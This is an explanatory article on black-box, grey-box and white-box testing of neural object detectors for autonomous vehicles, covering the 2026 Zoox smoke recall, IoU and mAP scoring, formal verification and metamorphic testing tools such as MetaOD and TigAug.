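# Black-box and grey-box verification and validation of neural object detectors for autonomous vehicles

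## What an object detector does in a vehicle, and what testers must show

An object detector is a neural network, together with its post-processing, that outputs boxes around the objects in a camera image or lidar scan. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", and a confidence score. An automated vehicle uses its detector to locate nearby road users and obstacles, and most of what the vehicle does next depends on these boxes. Testers often cannot see the network's weights. In black-box testing they choose the inputs and see only the final boxes, and in grey-box testing they also see some internal signals. In both cases they must show that the detector meets its stated requirements and that those requirements are enough for safe driving.

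A recall in July 2026 shows how easily detection and response can be confused. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its driverless vehicles on public roads. Its filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". According to the report, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon a fire scene on June 20 that was obscured by heavy smoke and not closed off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote support worker, and firefighters or other responders put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Nobody was hurt, Zoox found no similar events, and by July 15 it had sent new software to every vehicle.

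The public record does not establish that the detector failed. The only component listed in the report is the automated driving software as a whole, and the field for the cause was still blank when Zoox updated the filing on July 16. Such a fault could be in many parts of the vehicle, which combines cameras, lidar, radar and longwave infrared, according to the trade outlet The Robot Report. The vehicle did eventually brake and steer, so some part of the system reacted to something.

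### From one image to a driving decision

When a forward camera captures a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, the frame first passes through the detector's backbone, the large part of the network that turns pixels into feature maps. These are grids of numbers, coarser than the image, in which each cell encodes the visual patterns around one spot.

The network then generates candidate boxes. In Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design still used as the textbook example, a small "region proposal network" lays template boxes of several sizes and shapes over the feature map. It gives each template an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts the box's coordinates to fit better, as *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains. One pedestrian can produce dozens of overlapping candidates.

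Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring candidate box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left until every box has been kept or deleted. In Faster R-CNN, this cuts the candidates from thousands to hundreds, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The network then uses the features within each remaining box to compute a class, a score and a refined position. A second round of suppression and a confidence threshold produce the final list of detections.

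The detector can lose the pedestrian at any of these steps. There may have been no candidate box covering the right spot, or there may have been one whose final score fell just under the cut-off. Or a second pedestrian may have stood close by, so that the two boxes overlapped heavily and suppression deleted the one with the lower score. These failures look identical in the final list, because the box is absent in every case. A tester who can also see the candidates has some chance of telling the failures apart.

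Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions of the image and then classify them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in one pass over the image, which makes them faster. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes them as attractive for vehicles for this reason, but also lists small objects, occlusion, lighting and weather as areas where detectors for driving still need to be more robust. Two-stage detectors have historically been somewhat more accurate, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the gap has narrowed considerably.

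Some current detectors can run without non-maximum suppression, which that textbook describes as the final step for both families. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces a line of these detectors, from YOLOv10 onward, that learn to give one prediction per object. A grey-box method that uses the boxes suppression discards would not apply directly to them.

Lidar detectors differ from camera detectors more in their input than in their logic. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in space. Some networks read the points directly. Others first sort them into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars), and the columns let the network use standard two-dimensional image operations on a view from above, as *CoGoal3D* (2026) explains. Lidar detectors output three-dimensional boxes and can be one-stage or two-stage. A distant pedestrian may return only a few points,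 and *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that the now-dominant lidar designs ignore how sparse and incomplete the clouds are.

The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into tracks, each with a position and a velocity. The tracker can maintain a pedestrian's track when the detector misses them for one frame, and it can discard a false detection that appears only once. Prediction software then estimates where each tracked object will go, a planner picks a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Zoox (2026) describes its own software similarly and adds a separate collision checker, with its own perception, that can intervene if the planned path looks unsafe. A single missed box may therefore do no harm, and which misses matter depends on the rest of the vehicle.

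Perception also involves more than detection. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two Zoox employees, lists semantic segmentation alongside detection and tracking. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Smoke has no clear outline to put a box around, so it may well be handled by segmentation, which is one more reason not to attribute the June event to an object detector.

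### When a box counts as correct

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. The two almost never coincide, so testers need a way to judge whether they match closely enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose the annotator's box around the pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a strip 40 pixels wide:

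$$\text{IoU} = \frac{40 \times 100}{5{,}000 + 5{,}000 - 4{,}000} = \frac{4{,}000}{6{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

Whether that is a success depends on a preset threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the boxes match and the detector has found the pedestrian. At 0.7, they do not, and the result counts as two errors, a miss (a real object with no matching box) and a false alarm (a box with no matching object). The KITTI driving benchmark uses 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for cars, so the same relative error would pass for a pedestrian but fail for a car.

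For a sideways error, the formula reduces to $(w-d)/(w+d)$, where $w$ is the width of the box and $d$ is the shift. A 50-pixel-wide box can therefore be off by about 16 pixels at a threshold of 0.5, but by only 8 at 0.7. A distant pedestrian might be 10 pixels wide, and a 4-pixel error then gives an IoU of 0.43, which counts as a miss at either threshold. Three-dimensional boxes leave even less room for error. A box displaced by a tenth of its size in one direction has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box, but displacing it by a tenth in all three directions lowers the IoU to 0.57.

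Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Here is a made-up scene with three pedestrians and four predicted boxes, the second of which is the shifted box from above:

| Box | Confidence | IoU with nearest unmatched pedestrian | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
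| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | match | match |
| B | 0.90 | 0.67 | match | false alarm |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | false alarm | false alarm |
| D | 0.60 | 0.78 | match | match |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3. At 0.7, they fall to 2/4 and 2/3, though the detector has not changed. The confidence cut-off also affects these figures. If the vehicle ignores boxes with confidence below 0.65, it discards box D, and recall drops to 2/3 even at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Raising the cut-off usually reduces false alarms but increases misses.

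Mean average precision (mAP) is an attempt to get one number out of all this. The tester goes down the list from the most confident box to the least, notes the precision each time a box finds a new pedestrian, and averages those values over all the pedestrians, with a zero for any the detector never finds. At the 0.5 threshold, boxes A, B and D give precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is about 0.92. At 0.7 only A and D count, with precisions of 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.50. The mean of this figure over all classes is the mAP. (Benchmarks differ in the details, and some also average over a range of IoU thresholds.)

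mAP is convenient for comparing detectors but rather poor evidence of safety. It summarises performance across all confidence cut-offs, whereas a vehicle runs at only one. Because it averages over classes, several strong classes can hide a weak one. Missing a pedestrian two metres in front of the bumper also lowers the score exactly as much as missing one on the far pavement.

### Verification and validation

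In safety engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are enough for safe use. Suppose a detector must find at least 99% of unobstructed pedestrians within 40 metres, in daylight, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. To verify this, a tester runs the detector on labelled images that fit those conditions and calculates the percentage of pedestrians it finds.

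Validation includes checking whether the 40-metre requirement is itself right. A vehicle at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop, so 40 metres leaves some margin. At 70 km/h the same vehicle needs about 51 metres. The detector could then pass every verification test and the vehicle could still hit someone, because the requirement was wrong for that road.

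Whether a requirement is sufficient therefore depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, light and traffic conditions for which the developer designs the vehicle to drive itself. For example, 40 metres may be enough for a vehicle that never leaves slow city streets.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean something else. They usually split their labelled data into three parts. They train the network on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the third (the test set) for a final score. A high score on the validation set does not show whether the requirements are adequate. It is also not very good evidence for verification, since the developers picked the network partly because it did well on those images.

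Zoox says its safety process begins with hazard analyses. These lead to requirements and test scenarios, which engineers check in simulation, on closed courses and on the road. The company stages some scenes that are hard on perception at closed facilities because simulators reproduce them poorly and fleet recordings seldom contain them. Its main measure is an estimate of the whole system's miles driven per collision, injury and death, which must be significantly better than a benchmark for human drivers. This measure is closer to validation than any detector score, but Zoox concedes that it does not adequately cover rare collision-avoidance situations and keeps a separate test set for them. Outsiders mostly have to trust the method. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the published framework rests on the company's own methodology and assumptions, and that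 no independent body has certified it.

Detectors are also hard to verify with the methods used for ordinary software, where an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and review that code. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, which the car industry's functional-safety standard calls for, do not apply to a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its training data and may be encoded in hundreds of millions of weights. Testers without access to those weights are largely limited to running the detector on examples.

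### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a complete specification

Testing on examples would be less of a worry if engineers could write down exactly what the detector should do. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" describes people on a street, but a camera-based detector receives only an array of pixel values. A complete specification would have to give the correct boxes for every possible array. A full-HD colour frame holds about 6.2 million values, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible frames has roughly 15 million digits. Nobody can list them all, and nobody knows a rule for picking out the ones that show a pedestrian; if engineers had one, they could use it instead of the neural network.

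An image does not always contain enough information to label it correctly. A life-size advertisement on a bus shelter and a person standing behind its glass can produce nearly the same image. Annotators also have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a driver sitting in a parked car, a person on a scooter, or someone behind a van with one shoe showing. Those decisions depend on what the vehicle needs, so examining the image more closely will not resolve them.

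So engineers replace the sentence with two partial substitutes: a set of labelled examples, and a list of conditions like those in the 40-metre requirement, such as a minimum size, a maximum degree of occlusion, a range of light and weather, and a required recall. Both leave gaps. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, judges that training data cannot realistically capture all situations. It gives a carnival and a cycling event as examples of scenes that could lead an automated vehicle to wrong predictions. It also notes that networks often report high confidence on unfamiliar data, so a tester cannot rely on low confidence scores to find the gaps.

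Heavy smoke is a good candidate for such a gap. Suppose a vehicle's detector meets all its requirements for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic cones. The vehicle arrives at the fire scene of June 20 before any cones are out, and smoke hides the people and the fire engines. The detector returns few boxes or none, yet it may have made no error under its requirements, particularly if they exempt objects the camera cannot see. A box around an object cannot represent the danger of driving into a place where nothing is visible, which is roughly how the regulator's acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes the danger.

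It is unclear whether this happened at Zoox. The recall report describes the new software as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, which suggests that Zoox already expected its vehicles to handle smoke and that they fell short. But the company told Bloomberg, in a statement that appears in TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, that the update improves the detection of emergency scenes by "adding the ability" to detect heavy smoke in certain situations. That sounds more like a missing requirement. Neither text mentions requirements, and the recall report never refers to the operational design domain.

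In a letter to developers on July 8, NHTSA (2026) counted smoke among "basic safety conditions", along with flashing lights, flares, fire and cones, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term that in safety engineering covers a poor specification as well as poor performance. The distinction matters to testers. Tests against Zoox's requirements could have exposed the fault before the software went onto public roads in April, but only if those requirements included heavy smoke.

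## How much of the detector a tester can see

A tester who sees only a detector's final boxes cannot tell why one is missing. Seeing the candidate boxes as well can help explain it. With the weights, the tester could also calculate which small changes to the image would make the detector report the missing box. Researchers call these levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree about the boundaries between them.

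### Where the borders lie

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access for outside audits of AI systems in general. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as activations, the values that units inside the network take for a given input. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, and allows the auditor to train the system further. (A gradient measures how much an output would change if a weight or an input value changed slightly.) The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

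*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage criteria, which measure how much of a network's behaviour a test set has exercised. It defines grey-box criteria as those that use partial internal information but never weights or gradients. It classifies 73.4% of the criteria as grey-box, 13.9% as white-box and 12.7% as black-box. Neuron coverage, the share of units that a test set activates, is grey-box under this definition because it requires only activations.

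Other researchers would label the same test differently. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, discuss neuron coverage under white-box testing and put gradient-guided methods under grey-box testing, which is the reverse of Guo's scheme. Casper and colleagues give activations as an example of grey-box information in their definition, but their table of techniques reserves activation-based methods for white-box access. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) lists metamorphic testing as white-box, although it only requires altering an input and comparing the outputs.

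A supplier's statement that it did "white-box testing" is therefore not very informative unless the supplier also names the signals the testers used. For detectors, drawing the line at weights and gradients, as Guo does, is the most practical choice. A supplier can log candidate boxes or activations for an outside tester without giving away the network, but anyone who has the weights can copy it.

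### What a detector can reveal

The table orders the signals roughly by how much of the detector they expose.

| Signal | Access | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Final boxes and classes | black-box | the detector's normal output |
| Confidence scores | black-box | the normal output with its scores left in |
| Candidate boxes before suppression | grey-box | a log from just before the final step |
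| Repeated outputs with dropout on | grey-box | a network with dropout, and a switch to leave it on |
| Backbone activations | grey-box | a version of the software that exports feature maps |
| Weights and gradients | white-box | the network itself |

A tester who sees only the detector's final boxes can still count misses and false alarms on labelled images, at the confidence cut-off the vehicle uses. The tester can also change an image, for example by darkening it, and check whether any boxes disappear.

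Confidence scores let the tester try other cut-offs, calculate mAP, and check whether boxes scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. They also help a lot in searching for failures. If darkening an image slightly lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.81 to 0.74, the box is still there, but the tester has learned that more darkening is worth trying. Without scores, the tester sees no change until the box vanishes or moves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly distinguishes "score-based" attacks on machine-learning systems, which use confidence scores, from "decision-based" attacks, which use only the predicted labels.

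In principle, a tester can estimate gradients from scores by changing one input value at a time and recording how far the score moves. But a full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million values, so a detector that processes 30 frames per second would need about 58 hours for a single image. Practical methods change many values at once and accept a rougher estimate. A tester with the weights can calculate the gradient in one backward pass through the network.

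Candidate boxes help to explain misses. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, used them to trace each missed object to the step that lost it. Their procedure first looks for boxes that overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 after the network has refined their positions:

- If any such box scored at least 0.3 for the right class, the detector had found the object and suppression deleted the box.
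- If such boxes reached 0.3 only for a wrong class, the network confused two classes.
- If they stayed below 0.3 for every class, the network took the object for background.
- If no refined box overlaps the object enough, the procedure checks the original proposals. Either one of them was good enough and refinement spoiled it, or no proposal covered the object at all.

They applied this to Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, where the detector missed roughly 29% of the objects. It misclassified 58% of the missed objects as background and produced no adequate proposal for another 20%. Class confusion accounted for 12% of the misses, suppression of a correct box for 7%, and bad refinement for 2.5%.

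They also ran TIDE, a tool that sorts errors using only the final boxes. TIDE attributed about 42% of the misses to badly placed boxes, in some cases with the wrong class as well. Grey-box access showed that most of these misses came from the classifier. In some, the network had produced a well-placed box but gave a higher score to a badly placed one nearby, and suppression kept the wrong one. With only the black-box results, a developer might reasonably have concluded that the part of the network that positions boxes needed work.

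The method still needs labels, and it identifies which step failed but not why. The mix of causes depends on the images. On pictures from robots exploring underground, for example, Faster R-CNN classified 83% of the missed objects as background. None of the four image sets came from road driving, so the COCO percentages are probably a poor guide to how a vehicle's detector fails.

A tester who can leave dropout on can get a rough measure of the detector's uncertainty by running the same image repeatedly. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units on each pass, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. With dropout on, the boxes will differ a little from run to run. A pedestrian who gets a box in all 20 of 20 runs is probably a secure detection, while one who gets a box in 11 deserves closer testing. The tester needs no labels to notice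 this. However, the vehicle drives with dropout off, so the tester is studying a slightly different detector, and many detectors have no dropout layers.

Backbone activations show how the network encodes an image even where it outputs no box. Testers use them to measure coverage, to judge how unusual an image is for the network, and to predict errors. An activation of 3.7 means little by itself, so many of these methods first record the values that occur on the training data. For these methods, the tester needs the training data as well as the activations.

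A tester with access to the detector's weights and gradients can directly calculate a change to an image that makes the detector fail, retrain the network, or try to prove that no small change will make it miss an object.

### Cases that are hard to place

The confidence score that comes with each bounding box is black-box information because it is part of the detector's final output. Guo and colleagues treat prediction confidences this way, and NIST includes them in ordinary query access. Casper and colleagues, however, list sampling probabilities, a language model's rough equivalent, as grey-box. It seems best to classify a score by whether the detector normally outputs it. If the supplier adds the scores for every rejected class (pedestrian 0.48, cyclist 0.45), the tester has gained some grey-box access.

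NIST classes knowledge of the architecture without any activations as grey-box, but it is closer to outside-the-box in Casper and colleagues' categories. This knowledge can improve a test. A tester who learns that the network shrinks frames from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 knows that a pedestrian 30 pixels wide will shrink to 10, and can concentrate on distant pedestrians. The tester can also build a similar network, use its gradients to find images that make it fail, and try those on the real detector. But the tester still gets only boxes for each image, so this is better described as well-informed black-box testing.

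The training data also doesn't show how the network responds to anything, though it might reveal that only 2% of the images show night-time streets, or that some of the test images were also used in training. Guo and colleagues count some criteria as black-box even though they learn a compressed description of possible inputs from the training data. NIST, by contrast, includes training data in white-box knowledge, so a tester with every weight but no training data would have only grey-box access. That definition may suit the study of attacks, some of which aim to poison or extract the data. It makes less sense for verifying a finished detector, whose predicted boxes depend on its weights and code, whether or not the training images are still available.

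A simulator can report the exact position of every pedestrian it draws, including those behind a van. This saves the tester from labelling images by hand, but the information is only about the scene. If the detector returns only boxes, the tester has black-box access to it, however much the simulator reveals.

End-to-end driving networks are harder to classify. They turn sensor data directly into a planned path, and some also output bounding boxes. A tester evaluating the boxes has black-box access, because the boxes are final outputs. If the tester is evaluating the driving instead, the path is the final output and the boxes are extra information from inside the network, so the access is grey-box.

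In a network that outputs both boxes and a path, the path may not depend on the boxes, because both may come from the same feature maps through separate branches. The network could then brake for a pedestrian without drawing a box, or draw an accurate box and fail to brake. High recall on the boxes is therefore weak evidence about how the vehicle will drive until someone has checked that the two outputs respond to the same objects. One way to check is to remove a pedestrian from a simulated scene and compare the boxes and the path before and after.

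### Formal verification: what the weights make possible

Testing covers only the images the tester tries, however much of the detector the tester can see. Formal verification is a white-box method that tries to prove a property for every image in a defined region of input space.

A solver works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit in the network computes $2a - b$, and small changes to the image can move $a$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's value must then lie between $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1$. The solver carries such ranges through every layer to the output, which requires access to the weights (here 2 and −1). The ranges tend to grow wider than necessary along the way, and good solvers use much of their computation to tighten them.

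Researchers developed these solvers mainly for networks that assign one class to a whole image. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, adapted one to boxes. For an image $x_0$ with one object, whose true box is $G$, the property they try to prove is

$$|x - x_0| < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{IoU}(G, D(x)) > \tau$$

where $D(x)$ is the box the detector predicts for the altered image $x$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to the pixel values, and $\tau$ is the IoU threshold. In words, no sufficiently small change to the image can make the detector lose the object. They also define versions for several objects, for wrong classes and for false alarms. With exactly one true and one predicted box, a miss and a false alarm come to the same thing.

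The obstacle is that IoU is not one of the network's outputs, and calculating it requires a division, which most solvers do not support. Elboher and colleagues avoid the division by rewriting the condition. If $A_I$ is the area the boxes share and $A_U$ the area they cover together, then

$$\frac{A_I}{A_U} > \tau \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad A_I - \tau A_U > 0$$

They add layers to the end of the network that compute the shared area minus the threshold times the combined area. The output is a single new unit that is positive exactly when the box counts as correct. For a shared area of 4,000 pixels and a combined area of 6,000, the unit would be +1,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and −200 at 0.7. The solver, Alpha-Beta-CROWN, then has to prove that this unit stays positive. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries quick bounds, and finally splits the problem into smaller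 cases until it has an answer or runs out of time.

The paper trained three small detectors of five or six layers. One finds handwritten digits on a black background, another finds German traffic signs in 64×64-pixel images, and the third finds airport runways seen from approaching aircraft. The runway detector had a mean IoU of only 0.52, so a typical box barely passed the 0.5 threshold for a correct detection even on unaltered images.

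The results depend heavily on the threshold. For traffic signs, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the solver found counterexamples for 4 of 100 images at a threshold of 0.5, but for 58 at 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it verified all 100 images at a threshold of 0.5, but only 55 at 0.7.

On the digits, the method settled 423 of 680 queries within five minutes each, finding counterexamples for 240 and proving 183 safe. The best version of an earlier method, which never finds counterexamples, proved 240 safe, so it would have been the better choice for someone who mainly wanted proofs.

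The verified regions are tiny compared with the changes that occur in real driving. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 lets each value change by about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. If a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 40) stands in front of a pale wall (brightness 200) and their outline moves by one pixel, pixels along its edge change by 160 steps, over 60 times the limit. Dusk, rain or a different pedestrian would be even further outside the region. Each proof also covers only the region around one image and does not extend to the next image.

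Scale is another problem. A traffic-sign image of this size has about one five-hundredth as many values as a full-HD colour frame. The proofs also leave out post-processing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an object-detection benchmark with similar limits, from the solvers' annual competition. It uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and images of 52×52 pixels. The property requires only that at least one of the network's raw boxes still finds the object, so the detector could satisfy it and still miss the object if suppression deleted that box. In July 2026, *LipSSD* (2026) still described formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

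Some researchers are working on more realistic changes. The bibliography of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes several papers on certifying perception models against camera motion. A black-box tester could also get a guarantee through queries alone by using median smoothing, which *LipSSD* mentions as an attractive alternative. This method runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. The statistics of the noise then limit how far the median can move when someone changes the image by a bounded amount. But the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it applies to the smoothed detector, so it is of little use unless the vehicle also runs the detector many times on every frame.

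### Why access is usually partial

Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their networks secret. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* points out that customers such as governments acquire models without full intellectual property rights, and so cannot see the algorithms. A carmaker that buys a camera together with its perception software may be in the same position. Casper and colleagues describe a possible compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any calculation on the system but cannot copy its weights. A tester could then obtain gradients and activations while the network stayed on the supplier's computers.

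Even the developer's own testers may not have full access to the detector that runs in the vehicle. Engineers usually compile a trained network for the vehicle's computer, and the compiler may merge layers and round weights to fewer digits. Some activations then no longer exist as separate values, and the compiled program typically cannot calculate gradients. Rounding alone can change a result, since a box that scored 0.501 before compilation might score 0.498 afterwards and fall below a cut-off of 0.5. For the same reason, a proof about the original weights may not hold for the compiled ones. Developers may also train a smaller network to imitate a large one, which Sathyam and Li describe as a response to limits on computing power, memory and response time. A tester who has only the large network's weights then has white-box access to a different detector from the one in the vehicle.

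Frequent updates also make tests that rely on the network's internals harder to maintain. Zoox sent new software to its whole fleet within 25 days of the smoke incident, and Devanbu and colleagues imagine automated systems that retrain networks whenever the dataset changes. Retraining can alter every weight. A unit that used to respond to pedestrians may now respond to something else, so testers have to reset any threshold on its activation and redo any proof from the start. They can rerun black-box tests as long as the format of the bounding boxes stays the same, which is a reason to keep a good set of these tests even when the supplier is willing to share more.

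## Testing without labels by altering the input

Every black-box test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the detector's output is right. The oracle problem arises when an oracle is difficult or impossible to find or use (Zhang, *Validating autonomous driving*). The usual oracle for a detector is a set of boxes drawn by people, but new road images don't come with boxes, and drawing them is slow. LISA, a public collection of Californian traffic scenes, contains 113,888 annotated traffic lights (Lu, Wang and colleagues, *TigAug*, 2025). If an annotator needed ten seconds for each, the boxes would take about 316 hours, and they would cover only traffic lights. For lidar scans, *LiRTest* (2022) describes manual collection and labelling as "prohibitively expensive".

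Metamorphic testing avoids much of this work. The tester edits an image in a known way, runs the detector on both versions, and compares the two lists of boxes. The tester doesn't need to know what is in the image, only how the edit should affect the output, a rule called a metamorphic relation. For example, adding light rain should not change where the detector finds parked cars, so if a car's box disappears, something is probably wrong.

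### Relations between two lists of boxes

Let $D(x)$ be the list of boxes that the detector returns for image $x$. An edit $e$ turns $x$ into $e(x)$, and $f$ is the change that the edit should make to the list. The relation is then

$$D(e(x)) \approx_\theta f(D(x))$$

where $\approx_\theta$ means that the boxes in the two lists pair off one to one, with none left over, and that the boxes in each pair have the same class and an IoU of at least $\theta$. Without this tolerance almost every test would fail, because boxes shift by a pixel or two after nearly any edit.

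The change $f$ depends on the edit:

- **Adding rain or thin fog** should change nothing, so $D(e(x)) \approx_\theta D(x)$.
- **Inserting an object** $o$ that hides nothing should add one box, so $D(e(x)) \approx_\theta D(x) \cup \{G_o\}$, where $G_o$ is the true box of the new object. In a weaker version, the tester ignores any box around the new object and only checks that the others stay.
- **Turning a red traffic light green** should leave its box in place and change its class from "red" to "green".

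The tolerance has to be looser than the threshold for a correct detection. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide, and the detector's box is 10 pixels too far left in the original image and 10 pixels too far right in the edited one. Each has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box, so both are correct at a threshold of 0.5. But they are 20 pixels apart, so their IoU with each other is only $(50-20)/(50+20) \approx 0.43$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the tester would record a violation although both detections were correct.

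### MetaOD: inserting objects into photographs

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, presented MetaOD as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. It needs only black-box access and works in five steps:

1. **Extract objects.** MetaOD runs a segmentation network over a set of photographs and cuts out each object along its outline. From 1,000 photographs in the COCO collection it obtained 5,843 cut-outs in 79 classes. It then discards the smallest 90%, because small cut-outs are often blurred or incomplete.
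2. **Choose an object.** If the background photograph contains three birds, MetaOD picks the cut-out bird that looks most like them pixel by pixel and resizes it to their average size.
3. **Choose a place.** It pastes the object close to an existing one without covering anything. In a trial with 50 photographs and a pasted bird, this caused errors in 17% of the edited images, compared with 10% for random positions.
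4. **Compare the detections.** MetaOD removes the pasted object's box from the new output and treats the boxes from the original photograph as ground truth. It calculates mAP with an IoU threshold, which filters out small shifts, and records an error whenever the result is below 100%.
5. **Relocate.** After an error, it moves the pasted object towards the centre of the other objects and looks for further positions that still cause one.

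Wang and Su used MetaOD to test cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, along with four public detectors from Google's TensorFlow library. MetaOD generated 292,206 images and found erroneous results for 38,345 of them, or 13.1%. The rate varied only from 10.5% to 15.6% between detectors. In one traffic scene, a detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added another vehicle. Testing cost about $540 in fees in total.

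The 13.1% is not an estimate of how often these detectors fail. All the images came from 500 background photographs, so there were only 4,000 combinations of photograph and detector, with an average of more than nine errors per combination. One fragile bounding box can account for many of those errors. MetaOD also deliberately pastes objects where they are likely to cause errors, and step 5 starts from images that have already failed.

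The number of failing images also depends on how many objects the detector finds, because MetaOD makes ten insertions for each object detected in the original image. The most accurate public detector found 7,349 objects and produced 10,648 failing images, while IBM's service found 1,290 objects and produced 1,515. Comparing the totals would make the detector that found more objects look worse.

The test can miss some false alarms, because an extra box lowers average precision only if its score is higher than that of some correct box of the same class. If the pasted object causes a false alarm with the lowest score in the image, mAP can stay at 100% and MetaOD will not report an error. Wang and Su checked about 800 of the failing images by hand and found only missed objects and boxes around nothing, with no wrong classes or badly sized boxes.

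Wang and Su also used the failures to retrain a detector. They first trained it on 900 driving images, then compared three ways of continuing for another 10,000 steps. Its mAP averaged 9.3 (out of 100) with the same 900 images, 10.5 when they added 900 edited images that had caused errors, and 8.6 when they added 900 arbitrary edited images. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number, though the test set had only 100 images. Another limitation is that they reused the labels of the background photographs, which left the pasted objects unlabelled, so the detector may have learned to ignore those objects.

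None of the eight detectors was built for a particular vehicle. Researchers have since applied the method to traffic lights and lidar, and some now automate the writing of relations. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into relations. One such relation is that a vehicle approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light. These relations concern how the vehicle drives, so the detector may not be the cause of a violation.

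### Changing the weather and the traffic lights

MetaOD leaves everything in the photograph as it was except for the pasted object. TigAug, the tool that Lu and colleagues built for traffic-light detectors, can alter the whole scene or the lights themselves. It has 12 edits in three families:

| Family | Edits | What should happen to the boxes | Average fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain, snow, fog, lens flare | nothing | 42.6% |
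| Camera | overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | nothing | 41.8% |
| Traffic light | change colour, move, add, rotate, shrink | they change with the light | 36.5% |

To change a red light to green, TigAug cuts it out, fills the hole, and shifts the light's hue. It then turns the light upside down, so the lit green lamp is at the bottom where it belongs, and blends it back into the image. TigAug switches all the red and green lights in an image together, so lights that agreed before the edit still agree.

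Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on LISA and on a second dataset from Bosch, then ran them on edited test images. mAP fell by 39.8% on average. On LISA, it fell from 0.615 to 0.422 for YOLOv5 and from 0.459 to 0.212 for Faster R-CNN. Rotating the traffic lights lowered mAP the most (63.9%), followed by motion blur (63.5%), and shrinking the lights lowered it the least (17.1%).

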